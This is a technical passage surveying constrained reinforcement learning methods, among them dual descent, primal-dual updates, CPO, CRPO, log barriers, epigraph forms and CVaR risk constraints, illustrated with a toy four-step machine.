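A neural network of fixed size raises a similar difficulty, because it may be unable to represent the averaged policy. Paternain and colleagues therefore prove an approximate version. Suppose that for every policy the network can produce one whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in total in each state. If *R*\* is the best reward of any feasible policy and *D*\*<sub>θ</sub> is the lowest bound when only the network's policies count, then

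$$R^*-\big(B_0+\|\lambda_\varepsilon\|_1B\big)\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\;\le\; D^*_\theta\;\le\; R^*.$$

*B*₀ and *B* bound the reward and the costs at each step, and ‖λ<sub>ε</sub>‖₁ is the sum of the optimal Lagrange multipliers under slightly stricter limits. For example, if γ is 0.99, both bounds are 1, and the multipliers add up to 1, then an ε of 0.001 allows an error of 0.2 in a total reward that can reach 100. If no policy can meet the stricter limits, the multipliers are infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Paternain and colleagues also concede that most networks in use don't satisfy the assumption, because they output only the mean of the action and sometimes its variance. Such a network cannot represent, for example, an even choice between swerving left and swerving right.

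### The right price does not determine a policy

Zero duality gap means that the primal and dual problems have the same optimal value, but maximising the Lagrangian can still give an infeasible policy, even at the optimal multiplier. At λ = 0.8, the machine's fast and slow steps are both worth 0.2, so every policy maximises the Lagrangian, including always going fast, which reaches four times the constraint limit. At any other multiplier, the only maximising policy is either always fast or always slow, so no multiplier singles out the policies with one expected fast step.

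Chen and colleagues point out that, as in the linear program, an optimal policy must also exactly meet every limit that has a positive Lagrange multiplier. A standard learning algorithm does not favor such a policy over others that score equally well.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example without any artificial symmetry between steps. An agent monitors two regions and must spend at least a third of its time in each. Its goal is to spend the rest at a base, which it has to pass through to get from one region to the other. At the base it must leave for one of the regions, and in a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability is optimal and puts the agent in each place a third of the time.

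We could replace the two requirements with bonuses for time in each region, with time at the base worth 1. If either bonus is above 1, the agent does best by staying forever in the region with the larger bonus. If both are below 1, it returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the regions. If one equals 1 and the other is lower, the agent avoids the region with the lower bonus. If both equal 1, all policies earn the same. Fixed bonuses can therefore make the right policy one of many optimal policies, but never the only one.

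The same problem arises in constrained learning outside reinforcement learning. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) observes that a small duality gap makes the dual a good estimate of the optimal value, but does not guarantee that the dual's solution is even nearly feasible. The paper therefore bounds the constraint violation separately, using the curvature of the dual function.

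### Dual descent

Dual descent solves the priced problem completely, measures the cost of the resulting policy π<sub>k</sub>, and then updates the price:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(C(\pi_k)-d)\big).$$

The step size η determines how much a violation raises the Lagrange multiplier. With η = 0.3 and an initial multiplier of 0, the machine goes through the following rounds.

| Round | Price | Best policy | Cost | Reward |
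|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | all fast | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | all slow | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | all fast | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.5 | all slow | 0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 | all slow | 0 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.9 | all slow | 0 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 0.6 | all fast | 4 | 4 |

From round 3 onwards, the same four multiplier values repeat. Over one cycle, the average cost is 1, which meets the limit, and the average reward is 1.6, which is optimal. But each policy in the cycle either incurs four times the allowed cost or earns half the optimal reward. A mixture that picks one of the four policies at random is the all-or-nothing machine, which meets the limit only on average. A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 0.8, but the policy still jumps between the two extremes.

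The average cost approaches or stays below its limit because the Lagrange multiplier keeps a running total of past violations. Each update adds at least η times the excess cost, so if the multiplier starts at zero, the total excess after *T* rounds is at most the current multiplier divided by η. The machine's multiplier never exceeds 1.5, so its total excess never exceeds 5, and the average excess per round is at most 5/*T*. Any method that keeps its multipliers bounded has a similar guarantee, but only for the average over rounds.

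Paternain and colleagues show that dual descent needs a number of rounds at most proportional to 1/ε for a tolerance of ε. The remaining error also includes a term proportional to the step size, plus the error of the learning algorithm that solves the problem with the multipliers held fixed. The theorem bounds the value of the dual function at the final multipliers, but it does not bound how much the final policy violates the constraints.

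They tested the method on a grid where an agent can reach its goal over a short unsafe bridge or by a longer route over a safe one. The agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with probability 99%. When they solved each Lagrangian problem exactly, with a shortest-path algorithm, the duality gap effectively vanished. When they took one policy-gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly and settled near zero. In both cases the agent learned to use the safe bridge. Giving the policy a coarser view of the grid widened the gap, and with the coarsest view the agent failed to learn a successful policy.

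### One policy step for each price step

Solving a whole learning problem after every change to the Lagrange multiplier takes a lot of computation, most of which goes into policies for multiplier values that the algorithm soon abandons. Primal-dual methods instead alternate between improving the policy by one step and adjusting the multiplier by one step. Chen and colleagues prove that after *T* such rounds the average error is of order log(*T*)/√*T*. Apart from the logarithm, this matches earlier methods that solve the learning problem fully for each multiplier value.

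Lu and colleagues use an intermediate method that takes *K* policy steps per price step, starting each time from the previous policy. They also add a bonus for randomness to the reward so that the best policy changes smoothly with the price. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total number of policy steps needed to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε to the power 2 + 3/2<sup>K</sup>. The exponent is 3.5 with one step, 2.75 with two and 2.375 with three, so a few extra steps bring most of the benefit of a full solution.

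The natural policy gradient primal-dual method of Ding and colleagues has one of the clearest guarantees. It stores a probability for each action in each state and updates it by multiplication:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)&\;\propto\;\pi_t(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{\eta_1}{1-\gamma}\big[A_r^{t}(s,a)-\lambda_t A_c^{t}(s,a)\big]\Big),\\
\lambda_{t+1}&=\text{the point of }[0,\lambda_{\max}]\text{ nearest to }\lambda_t+\eta_2\big(C(\pi_t)-d\big).
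\end{aligned}
$$

The advantage *A*<sub>r</sub>(*s,a*) is how much more reward the agent can expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following its policy than from following the policy from the start. *A*<sub>c</sub> is the same quantity for cost. Actions with a positive priced advantage become more likely. The symbol ∝ means the algorithm rescales the results to add up to 1.

If rewards and costs are between 0 and 1 per step and some policy stays below the limit by ξ, suitable step sizes give

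$$
\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(R^*-R(\pi_t)\big)\le\frac{7}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T},\qquad
\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(C(\pi_t)-d\big)\right]_+\le\frac{2/\xi+4\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T}.
$$

The subscript + replaces negative values with zero. Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions, and both hold even though the problem is not convex in the policy, so the method cannot get stuck at a poor local optimum. However, the constants are large. With γ = 0.99, the bound on the reward shortfall is 70,000/√*T*, while the total reward is at most 100. The bound is therefore informative only after 490,000 updates, and it takes 4.9 billion updates to fall to 1% of the maximum reward. A small safety margin ξ also weakens the bound on violations.

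Both inequalities apply to averages because individual policies need not improve steadily. Each policy step raises reward minus λ times cost at the current λ, but the reward may fall or the cost may rise. On the machine, a policy step changes the log-odds of going fast in proportion to 0.8 − λ, and a multiplier step changes λ in proportion to 4*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability of going fast at each step. If the multiplier is rising when it reaches 0.8, *p* must still be above its target of 1/4. The multiplier therefore rises past 0.8 and pushes *p* below the target. It then falls and the process reverses, so the policy still circles the solution, although it now changes gradually.

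Lu and colleagues observed such oscillation when they ran this method on a problem with one state and two actions. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes oscillation near the constraint boundary as common, and adds that progress can be slow and sensitive to the relative step sizes for the policy and the Lagrange multiplier. Extra penalty terms can damp the oscillation.

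Ding and colleagues can eliminate the average violation by running the method with a slightly stricter limit. This lowers the reward by an amount of the same order as the tightening, and individual policies may still exceed the original limit.

Jain and colleagues also found that the method's results varied widely with its two step sizes, even on a small grid whose transition probabilities they knew exactly. The theoretically correct step sizes depend on properties of the problem that are usually unknown, and performed poorly on individual problems. They replace both updates with rules borrowed from betting algorithms, which need no step sizes and retain the 1/√*T* rate.

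### Neural networks and language models

The same two updates apply to neural networks with little change. *CSPO* (2026) calls the scheme the canonical first-order approach to constrained decision processes and notes that it underlies PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a standard learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. Adding a constraint to PPO mainly requires a second network to predict costs and a single number, the Lagrange multiplier, to weight them.

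In practice, the policy update and the Lagrange multiplier update use different measurements of cost. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026) examines three reference implementations of PPO-Lagrangian. The policy update depends on how the cost would change with the policy's parameters, so it uses the cost network's predictions. The multiplier update needs only the size and sign of the violation, so it uses the costs that the agent actually incurred. If the cost network is wrong, the multiplier can rise correctly while the policy changes in the wrong direction. The default step size is 0.0003 for the policy and 0.035 or 0.05 for the multiplier, a ratio of more than 100. The two step sizes are in different units, so this ratio does not prove that the multiplier changes faster. But the older convergence proofs that Paternain and colleagues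 discuss require the policy to adapt so quickly that the multiplier is almost constant by comparison, and these defaults do not ensure that.

Developers use the same approach to fine-tune language models, which have far too many states for a linear program. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes an earlier method that trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then applies reinforcement learning to the resulting Lagrangian. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with Pythia-70m, a small language model. For each batch of answers, it updates the multiplier, subtracts the harm score times the multiplier from the helpfulness score, and makes one PPO update. *LACONIC* (2026) instead limits the average length of a model's answers, so the multiplier sets the penalty on length.

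The proven guarantees are weaker for these larger problems. The bounds of Ding and colleagues assume exact values for every policy. When the algorithm has to estimate those values from sampled episodes, the number of episodes needed to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε⁴, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many. For policies with fewer parameters than state-action pairs, the bounds also contain an approximation error that further training does not remove.

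## The case for updating the policy without learned multipliers

A learned Lagrange multiplier rises only after the policy has exceeded its limit. This delay is harmless in a simulator, but a robot learning on a factory floor can injure someone before the multiplier has risen enough. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, observed the delay in a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for leaving a narrower safe area. With a primal-dual method, the robot roughly met its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. The multiplier needed to enforce the limit then rose faster than the algorithm could raise the learned one, and the cost spiked. In simpler tasks, starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the policy safe but could greatly reduce its reward.

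*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) points out that a multiplier can also take many updates to fall after the policy has become safe, and that until it does, the algorithm keeps giving up reward to reduce a cost that is already low enough.

Primal methods compute each update from the current policy's rewards and costs. Some compute multipliers for an update but don't carry them over to the next one.

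### Constrained policy optimization

The method of Achiam and colleagues, constrained policy optimization (CPO), looks at each update for the best policy close to the current one that should meet the limit. The agent has not tried these nearby policies, so CPO has to predict their costs from episodes of the current policy π<sub>k</sub>. It does this with the cost advantage *A*<sub>c</sub> of each action under π<sub>k</sub>:

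$$
\begin{aligned}
\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\;a\sim\pi}\big[A_r^{k}(s,a)\big]\\
\text{subject to}\quad & C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\;a\sim\pi}\big[A_c^{k}(s,a)\big]\le d,\\
& \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.
\end{aligned}
$$

The actions in these averages come from the new policy, but the states come from the old one, so the prediction leaves out the change in which states the policy visits. Take the earlier example of a side road with a risky shortcut, where the expected cost is the probability of entering the road times the probability of then taking the shortcut. If both are 0.1, the cost is 0.01. For a policy that raises both to 0.5, the formula adds 0.04 for entering more often and 0.04 for taking the shortcut more often, and predicts 0.09. The true cost is 0.25. With a limit of 0.1, the policy would satisfy the limit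 according to the prediction, although its true cost is two and a half times the limit.

For small changes the error is small, because the prediction has the right value and the right slope at the current policy, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes. The last line of the problem keeps changes small. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones, and the policies within δ form the trust region. Achiam and colleagues prove that any policy meeting both conditions satisfies

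$$C(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\; d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,M}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

*M* is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the cost advantage averaged over the new policy's actions. The bound applies to every update rather than to an average over training, so in this respect it is stronger than the primal-dual theorems. But it can be very loose. With δ = 0.01, *M* = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the cost can exceed the limit by about 1.3. With γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is 140, although no policy can have a discounted total cost above 100 if each step costs at most 1.

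Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update, which replaces the trust region with a safety margin that grows with the KL divergence. If the first policy is feasible, every later one is too, and the reward never falls. But when γ is close to 1, the margin is so large that the policy hardly changes, so CPO uses the trust region instead, even though an update may then violate the constraints.

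The four-step machine is an easy case because its state only records the step, so the policy cannot change which states the machine visits, and the prediction is exact. If the initial policy goes fast with probability 0.1 at each step, each CPO update raises this probability as far as the trust region allows until it reaches 1/4, where it stays. The multiplier in CPO's local problem at that point is 0.8, the value that dual descent kept overshooting. CPO computes it by dividing the slope of the reward by the slope of the cost.

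### From the theorem to the code

Even the local problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network. For a small change Δ in the network's parameters, CPO therefore solves

$$\max_{\Delta}\; g^{\top}\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi_k)-d+b^{\top}\Delta\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta\le\delta,$$

where *g* and *b* are the gradients of the reward and the cost, and the matrix *H* describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction. This is a convex program. Its dual has only two unknowns when there is one cost limit, and Achiam and colleagues solve it with a formula.

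The bound requires only that the two conditions of the original local problem hold exactly, even if the new policy is not the best one available. The code departs from this requirement in several places.

| Step in the code | What it does | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and quadratic models | Treats reward and cost as linear in the parameters and the KL divergence as quadratic | The proposed policy may break either condition |
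| Sampling | Estimates *g*, *b*, *H* and the current cost from a batch of episodes | Both conditions may hold in the batch but not in reality |
| Truncated conjugate gradient | Solves equations involving *H* approximately, in a limited number of iterations | The proposal may miss the cost condition or leave the trust region even in the simplified problem |
| Line search | Shortens the step until the batch estimates meet both conditions | Repairs the modelling and solver errors, but not the sampling error |
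| Recovery step | Ignores reward and only reduces cost when the simplified problem has no solution | The new policy can remain above the limit by more than the bound allows |

After the line search, the remaining gap comes mainly from sampling, except when the recovery step is in use. Adding an error term to the formula can't close that gap by itself, because *M* is a maximum over all states and a batch of episodes contains only some of them.

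In the experiments, Achiam and colleagues trained small networks to control a point mass, the four-legged robot and a simple humanoid. They gave the primal-dual baseline the same trust-region updates. CPO kept the cost close to the limit throughout training, and almost exactly at it in the point-mass tasks. In most tasks, however, CPO constrained a stricter cost, which added a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state. This extra margin offset almost all of the approximation errors. Without it, the policies still came close to meeting the true limit.

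The recovery step can also permanently lower the reward. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) describes a problem with a cost limit of zero in which the agent must enter a second state to earn any reward. In that state, one action is safe and rewarding, and the other incurs the cost. The best policy enters and takes the safe action. Early in training, the agent still sometimes takes the wrong action, so CPO goes into recovery, and one way to cut the cost is to enter less often. CPO can never raise the probability of entering in this example, so if that probability starts at 0.5, the agent never earns more than half the optimal reward.

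Wagner and colleagues instead require each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the cost reduction available within the trust region, which leaves some room to improve the reward. In problems with finitely many states and actions, the exact version of this update converges to the best policy among those with the lowest possible cost. But they assume that the policy is trained in a simulator, and they do not try to keep it safe during training.

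### Switching between reward and cost

Xu and colleagues' method, constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO), does without the local problem. It first estimates the current policy's costs. If every cost is below its limit plus a small tolerance, CRPO takes an ordinary learning step to increase reward and adds the policy to a list of candidates. Otherwise, it picks one of the violated costs and takes an ordinary step to reduce it. At the end, it returns a policy drawn uniformly at random from the list.

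Suppose the machine's probability of going fast starts at 0.1, each step changes it by 0.1, and the tolerance is also 0.1. The probability rises to 0.2 and then to 0.3, where the expected cost of 1.2 exceeds the permitted 1.1. CRPO then alternates between 0.2 and 0.3. The list contains only policies with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, so whichever policy CRPO returns is safe. But about half the policies it ran during training were unsafe, and the last one may have been safe or unsafe.

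For a table of states and actions, Xu and colleagues prove that the returned policy's expected shortfall in reward and expected excess cost both shrink in proportion to 1/√*T* over *T* updates. The theorem doesn't cover the last iterate or the policies that failed the test. Each policy on the list passed the test individually, so its excess cost is at most the tolerance plus the estimation error. This is a stronger safety guarantee than the primal-dual averages give, because in those a very safe policy can make up for a dangerous one. The reward guarantee is still an average over the list.

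CRPO needs no safe starting policy, which makes it easy to use, but from an unsafe start it has to run unsafe policies until the cost comes down. Xu and colleagues prove that with two-layer neural networks, the excess cost shrinks as 1/√*T*, plus an error that depends on the network's width. The best rate then known for a primal-dual method was 1/*T*<sup>1/4</sup>. They also tested CRPO on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, each with two cost limits. CRPO's costs fell below the limits sooner than those of a primal-dual method with a tuned step size, then stayed close to the limits. Wagner and colleagues object that when violations are frequent or hard to remove, a switching rule spends nearly all its updates on reducing cost, so the agent learns little of the task.

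### Log barriers

The logarithmic barrier that interior-point solvers use for linear programs also works for policies. With one cost limit, the method maximises

$$B(\pi)=R(\pi)+\kappa\,\log\big(d-C(\pi)\big),$$

where κ is a small positive number. As the cost approaches the limit, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity. The gradient is

$$\nabla B=\nabla R-\frac{\kappa}{d-C(\pi)}\,\nabla C,$$

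so the barrier acts like a Lagrange multiplier of κ/(*d* − *C*), which depends only on the current policy and rises before any violation occurs. On the machine with κ = 0.1, this multiplier is about 0.17 when the expected cost is 0.4 and 10 when it is 0.99. The barrier function is highest at a cost of 0.875, where the multiplier is 0.8 and the reward is 1.5. Reducing κ to 0.01 brings the cost to 0.9875 and the reward to 1.59, close to the optimum of 1.6.

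The barrier alone does not keep the policy safe, because an update of fixed size could cross the constraint limit. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) therefore shrinks the step as the policy nears the limit, using a cautious estimate of the remaining margin *d* − *C*. It proves that with high probability every iterate is feasible, but for general non-convex problems it only guarantees reaching a point where the gradient is almost zero. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that in a CMDP the last iterate of the same algorithm is close to the global optimum. The remaining error depends on how well the chosen family of policies can represent the best one.

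The method must start from a policy with a known margin below every limit, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined and no algorithm can keep all its policies safe if the first one isn't. The cost estimates must also be accurate, because the gradient divides by the margin. If the true margin is 0.01 and the estimate can be off by 0.01 either way, the estimated multiplier can be anything from half its true value to infinity. In Ni and Kamgarpour's analysis, the number of episodes needed for a reliable gradient grows with the fourth power of 1/(*d* − *C*), so halving the margin requires 16 times as many episodes.

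To keep the policy from drifting too close to the constraint limit, Ni and Kamgarpour assume that near it, some change of parameters always lowers every nearly violated cost at a reasonable rate. Without this assumption, the margin can become exponentially small as κ shrinks. The total number of samples grows as 1/ε⁶ for an error of ε, ignoring logarithms, compared with 1/ε⁴ for a primal-dual method that only guarantees zero violation on average. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes a million times as many samples. Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether safe exploration requires this many or whether a better algorithm or proof would reduce the number.

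Some methods put the barrier into the trust region instead. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) changes how distance between policies is measured so that the trust region around a safe policy contains only safe policies. If the algorithm started from a safe policy and solved each update exactly, it would never violate the constraint. In practice it has to estimate the distance, and errors can make the policy unsafe, so the code includes a recovery step like CPO's. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) approximates this method with less computation by adding a penalty to the standard PPO objective, but it drops the requirement that policies stay safe during training.

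### A budget in place of a price

The epigraph form is aimed at problems in which no violation is acceptable. So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that minimises a task loss *J*, the negative of the reward. A function *h* is positive if the agent ever enters an unsafe state and at most zero otherwise. They add a variable *z*, a budget for the task loss, and solve

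$$\min_{z}\; z\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{\pi}\,\max\big\{h(\pi),\;J(\pi)-z\big\}\le 0.$$

The inner problem is to find a safe policy whose loss stays within a fixed budget. If the inner minimum is zero or less, such a policy exists and the budget can be reduced. If it is positive, none does and the budget must be raised. The outer problem is therefore a one-dimensional search for the smallest workable budget, which bisection solves quickly by halving the interval at each step.

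The construction also works for a limit on expected cost. On the machine, let *x* be the expected number of fast steps, so that *h* is *x* − 1 and *J* is −(0.8 + 0.8*x*). A budget of −2 requires a reward of 2. This is too tight, because the larger of *h* and *J* minus the budget can't be brought below about 0.22. With a budget of −1.6, the minimum is zero, and only policies with one expected fast step achieve it. At the correct Lagrange multiplier, by contrast, all policies were equally good, including always going fast.

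When the limit is zero, the Lagrangian has a further problem. It is

$$J(\pi)+\lambda\sum_t \max\big\{0,\,h(s_t)\big\},$$

and its derivative with respect to λ is the total violation, which is never negative. Each violation during training therefore raises the multiplier, and nothing ever lowers it. The gradient of the violation term is multiplied by λ, so the policy updates grow with it and training becomes unstable. Dividing the whole expression by 1 + λ prevents this, but then the gradient of the task loss shrinks towards zero. Nor does the earlier theorem bound the multiplier here, since it needs a policy strictly below the limit and no total of non-negative costs can be below zero. In the epigraph form, *z* is subtracted from *J* instead of multiplying anything. It affects which of the two terms is larger, and so which gradient the update follows, but not the size of either gradient.

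The policy network in So and Fan's method takes the state and the remaining budget as input, and the budget falls at each step by the loss just incurred. They train the network with a modified PPO over a range of budgets, run bisection on the learned value function, and train another network to predict the best initial budget for each state.

So and Fan tested their epigraph-form method on a simulated F-16 that had to settle at a low altitude without hitting the ground or leaving a flight corridor. The aircraft stayed safe in 82.3% of runs and settled at the target in 84.3%. With a Lagrangian method that used a more elaborate multiplier update, it stayed safe in 82.7% of runs but settled in only 1.2%. Some starting states may have been impossible to save, so not every unsafe run is necessarily a failure of the method. However, a fixed budget of 1.8 gave a safety rate of 85.6%, slightly higher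 than the learned budget did, which So and Fan attribute to errors in the network that predicts the budget. The epigraph form is exactly equivalent to the original problem only when the inner problem's value is exact.

In *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) extend the method to teams of robots, where each robot can solve the outer problem for itself. They report no safety failures in tests with small drones. Researchers have also applied the epigraph form to CMDPs with uncertain transition models.

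### Hybrids, and the primal-dual reply

CPO needs special treatment when no policy in the trust region meets the limit. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) removes this case by replacing the limit with a penalty of σ per unit of cost above the limit and no penalty below it. If σ is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier, the penalised problem has the same solution as the original. On the machine, a σ of 1 is enough. One more fast step adds 0.8 to the penalised objective below the limit and subtracts 0.2 above it, so the best policy has exactly one expected fast step. Under a plain Lagrangian with a multiplier of 1, the best policy would be to go slow at every step.

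The resulting algorithm, FCPO, combines this penalty with a trust region. The penalty has a kink at the limit, which makes it awkward to optimise directly, so FCPO uses the alternating direction method of multipliers to split each update into simpler problems. This method adjusts multipliers inside each update, so FCPO is not purely primal. An idealised version never increases the total violation and never leaves the feasible set once inside it. The practical version drops the terms that ensure these two properties, and its bound on excess cost contains the same trust-region term as CPO's.

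Sun and colleagues compared FCPO with four other methods on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. FCPO's average cost was below the limit in six tasks, and CPO's in four. In a swimming task, FCPO earned a reward of 147 with a cost of 19.4, while CPO earned 39 with a cost of 26.7. FCPO exceeded the limit in the two tasks where a robot has to reach a goal among obstacles, with costs of 29.8 and 31.4. Changing σ from 5 to 40 made little difference to the results.

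These figures come from models trained with a single random seed and tested with ten, so they do not measure how much results vary between training runs. The tests used a deterministic version of each policy, which can have a different cost from the randomised policy that the algorithm trained. In one task, the results for P3O, another penalty method, are identical to CPO's, which looks like a copying error.

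Sun and colleagues report that CPO's calculations with *H* make it 22–32% slower. *CSPO*, which defends the primal-dual approach, also objects to the extra computation in trust-region methods and cites earlier experiments in which simpler methods did as well or better. It attributes the extra computation to inverting *H*, which is slightly inaccurate because CPO uses the conjugate gradient method to avoid the inversion. CPO still requires extra computation, however, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also calls it more complex to implement than PPO-Lagrangian.

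The more serious reply is that primal methods also depend on estimated costs. An unsafe policy can pass CPO's line search or CRPO's test if the sampled episodes happen to have low costs, and the log barrier avoids this only with many more samples. Careful tuning can also make a primal-dual method safe in practice. In a small grid world, Ni and Kamgarpour found that a primal-dual method with hand-tuned step sizes stayed within its limits throughout training, although it needed more samples than their own method, which required no such tuning.

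*CSPO* acknowledges that multipliers react late and corrects for this. When the policy exceeds its cost limit, the algorithm immediately raises the effective multiplier by an amount proportional to the excess and inversely proportional to the square of the cost gradient's length. A steeper cost function therefore gets a smaller correction, which reduces overshooting. Because the correction is zero when the predicted cost is within the limit, it can't prevent the first violation, though it can shorten one.

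## The case for constraining risk and single episodes

A policy can be exactly optimal for the expected-cost problem and still cause occasional disasters. On the four-step machine, three quite different policies each have an expected reward of 1.6 and an expected cost of 1, so all three are optimal when the limit is 1.

| | Fast once, then slow | Fast with probability 0.25 at each step | Always fast in a quarter of episodes, otherwise always slow |
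|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Expected cost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Episodes with a cost above 1 | none | 26.2% | 25% |
| Average cost over the worst quarter of episodes | 1 | 2.22 | 4 |

If a cost of 1 represents a scratch and a cost of 4 represents a wreck, nobody would be indifferent between these policies. Low-cost episodes also don't help anyone who was near the machine during a high-cost one.

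Changing the costs of individual steps cannot distinguish the second policy from the third, because they have the same occupancy measure. A requirement that distinguishes them has to depend on which steps occur together in one episode.

Trained policies can have the same defect. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25 per episode. On one task, CPO's average cost was 19, but its average over the worst tenth of episodes was 139. It also earned a reward of only 2.9, against about 25 for the best algorithms. In the other eight combinations of algorithm and task, the average cost was above the limit, so CPO's result on that task is the only one in which the average met the limit while the worst episodes exceeded it.

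### Measuring a bad episode

A chance constraint caps at δ the probability that an episode's total cost *C* exceeds the limit *d*. This is equivalent to capping the value at risk, the smallest number that the cost stays at or below in at least a fraction 1 − δ of episodes. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) notes that value at risk suits problems with a clear failure state, such as a collision, but does not reflect how far the cost exceeds the threshold. With δ = 0.25, a chance constraint allows the machine that wrecks itself in a quarter of episodes and rules out the one that goes fast independently at each step, even though the second machine's bad episodes are much milder.

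Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of episodes, takes the size of the cost into account. It has a useful formula:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\nu}\left\{\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)_+\big]\right\}.$$

The subscript + again replaces negative values with zero. If ν is the cost that separates the worst fraction α of episodes from the rest, the second term is the average amount by which those episodes exceed ν, and adding ν gives their average cost. Any other ν gives the same number or a larger one. For the machine that goes fast with probability 0.25 at each step, ν = 2 gives 2.22, the average cost of the worst quarter of episodes, while ν = 1 gives 2.27 and ν = 3 gives 3.02.

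If costs are never negative, setting ν = 0 gives E[*C*]/α as an upper bound on the CVaR. Limiting the expected cost to α*d* therefore keeps the CVaR at or below *d*, but it can waste a lot of reward. To keep the machine's worst-quarter average at 1, this method would limit the expected cost to 0.25, which limits the reward to 1.0. Going fast once also meets the CVaR limit and earns 1.6.

CVaR belongs to a larger family, the optimized certainty equivalents, which Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, use for constrained learning. For costs, these measures have the form

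$$\rho(C)=\min_{t}\big\{t+\mathbb{E}[g(C-t)]\big\}.$$

The variable *t* is like money set aside for damage, and *g* is like the penalty for setting aside too little or too much. Choosing *g*(*u*) = *u*₊/α gives CVaR, *g*(*u*) = *u* gives the average, and *g*(*u*) = *u* + *u*²/2 gives the average plus half the variance, which is 1, 1.375 and 2.5 for the three machines.

A static risk measure applies once, to the total cost of the episode. A nested one applies at every step, to the immediate cost plus the risk already calculated for the steps that follow. Nested measures are easier to compute, because an algorithm can work backwards from the last step using the original states, but they can be very pessimistic. For the machine that goes fast independently at each step, going fast makes up the worst quarter of outcomes each time, so the nested CVaR is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, even though only one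 episode in 256 costs 4. The all-or-nothing machine also has a nested CVaR of 4, so this measure does not distinguish the two either. A designer who wants to limit what happens in a given fraction of episodes needs a static measure.

All of these measures are defined for a single transition model, whereas robust CMDPs require the limits to hold for every model in a set.

### Adding the accumulated cost to the state

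Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, explain that a chance constraint does not fit the linear program for CMDPs because it depends on whole episodes. Adding the accumulated cost to the state solves this. The final state then contains the total cost, so each static constraint becomes a limit on an expected cost charged at the end of the episode.

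| Requirement | Charge at the end | Limit on the expected charge |
|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint | 1 if *C* > *d*, otherwise 0 | δ |
| Almost-sure constraint | 1 if *C* > *d*, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, for a fixed ν | (*C* − ν)₊ | α(*d* − ν) |

This is an ordinary CMDP with more states, so the linear program solves it exactly. The same construction works for any other function of the total cost, such as the smooth one in *SteinGate*.

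The policy can now also react to the accumulated cost, which may increase its reward a lot. Suppose a fault outside the machine's control adds a cost of 1 to the first step in half of all episodes, and an episode's total cost must never exceed 1. A policy that depends only on the current step has to go slow throughout and earns a reward of 0.8. A policy that also depends on the cost so far can go fast once in each episode without a fault, and it earns 1.2 on average.

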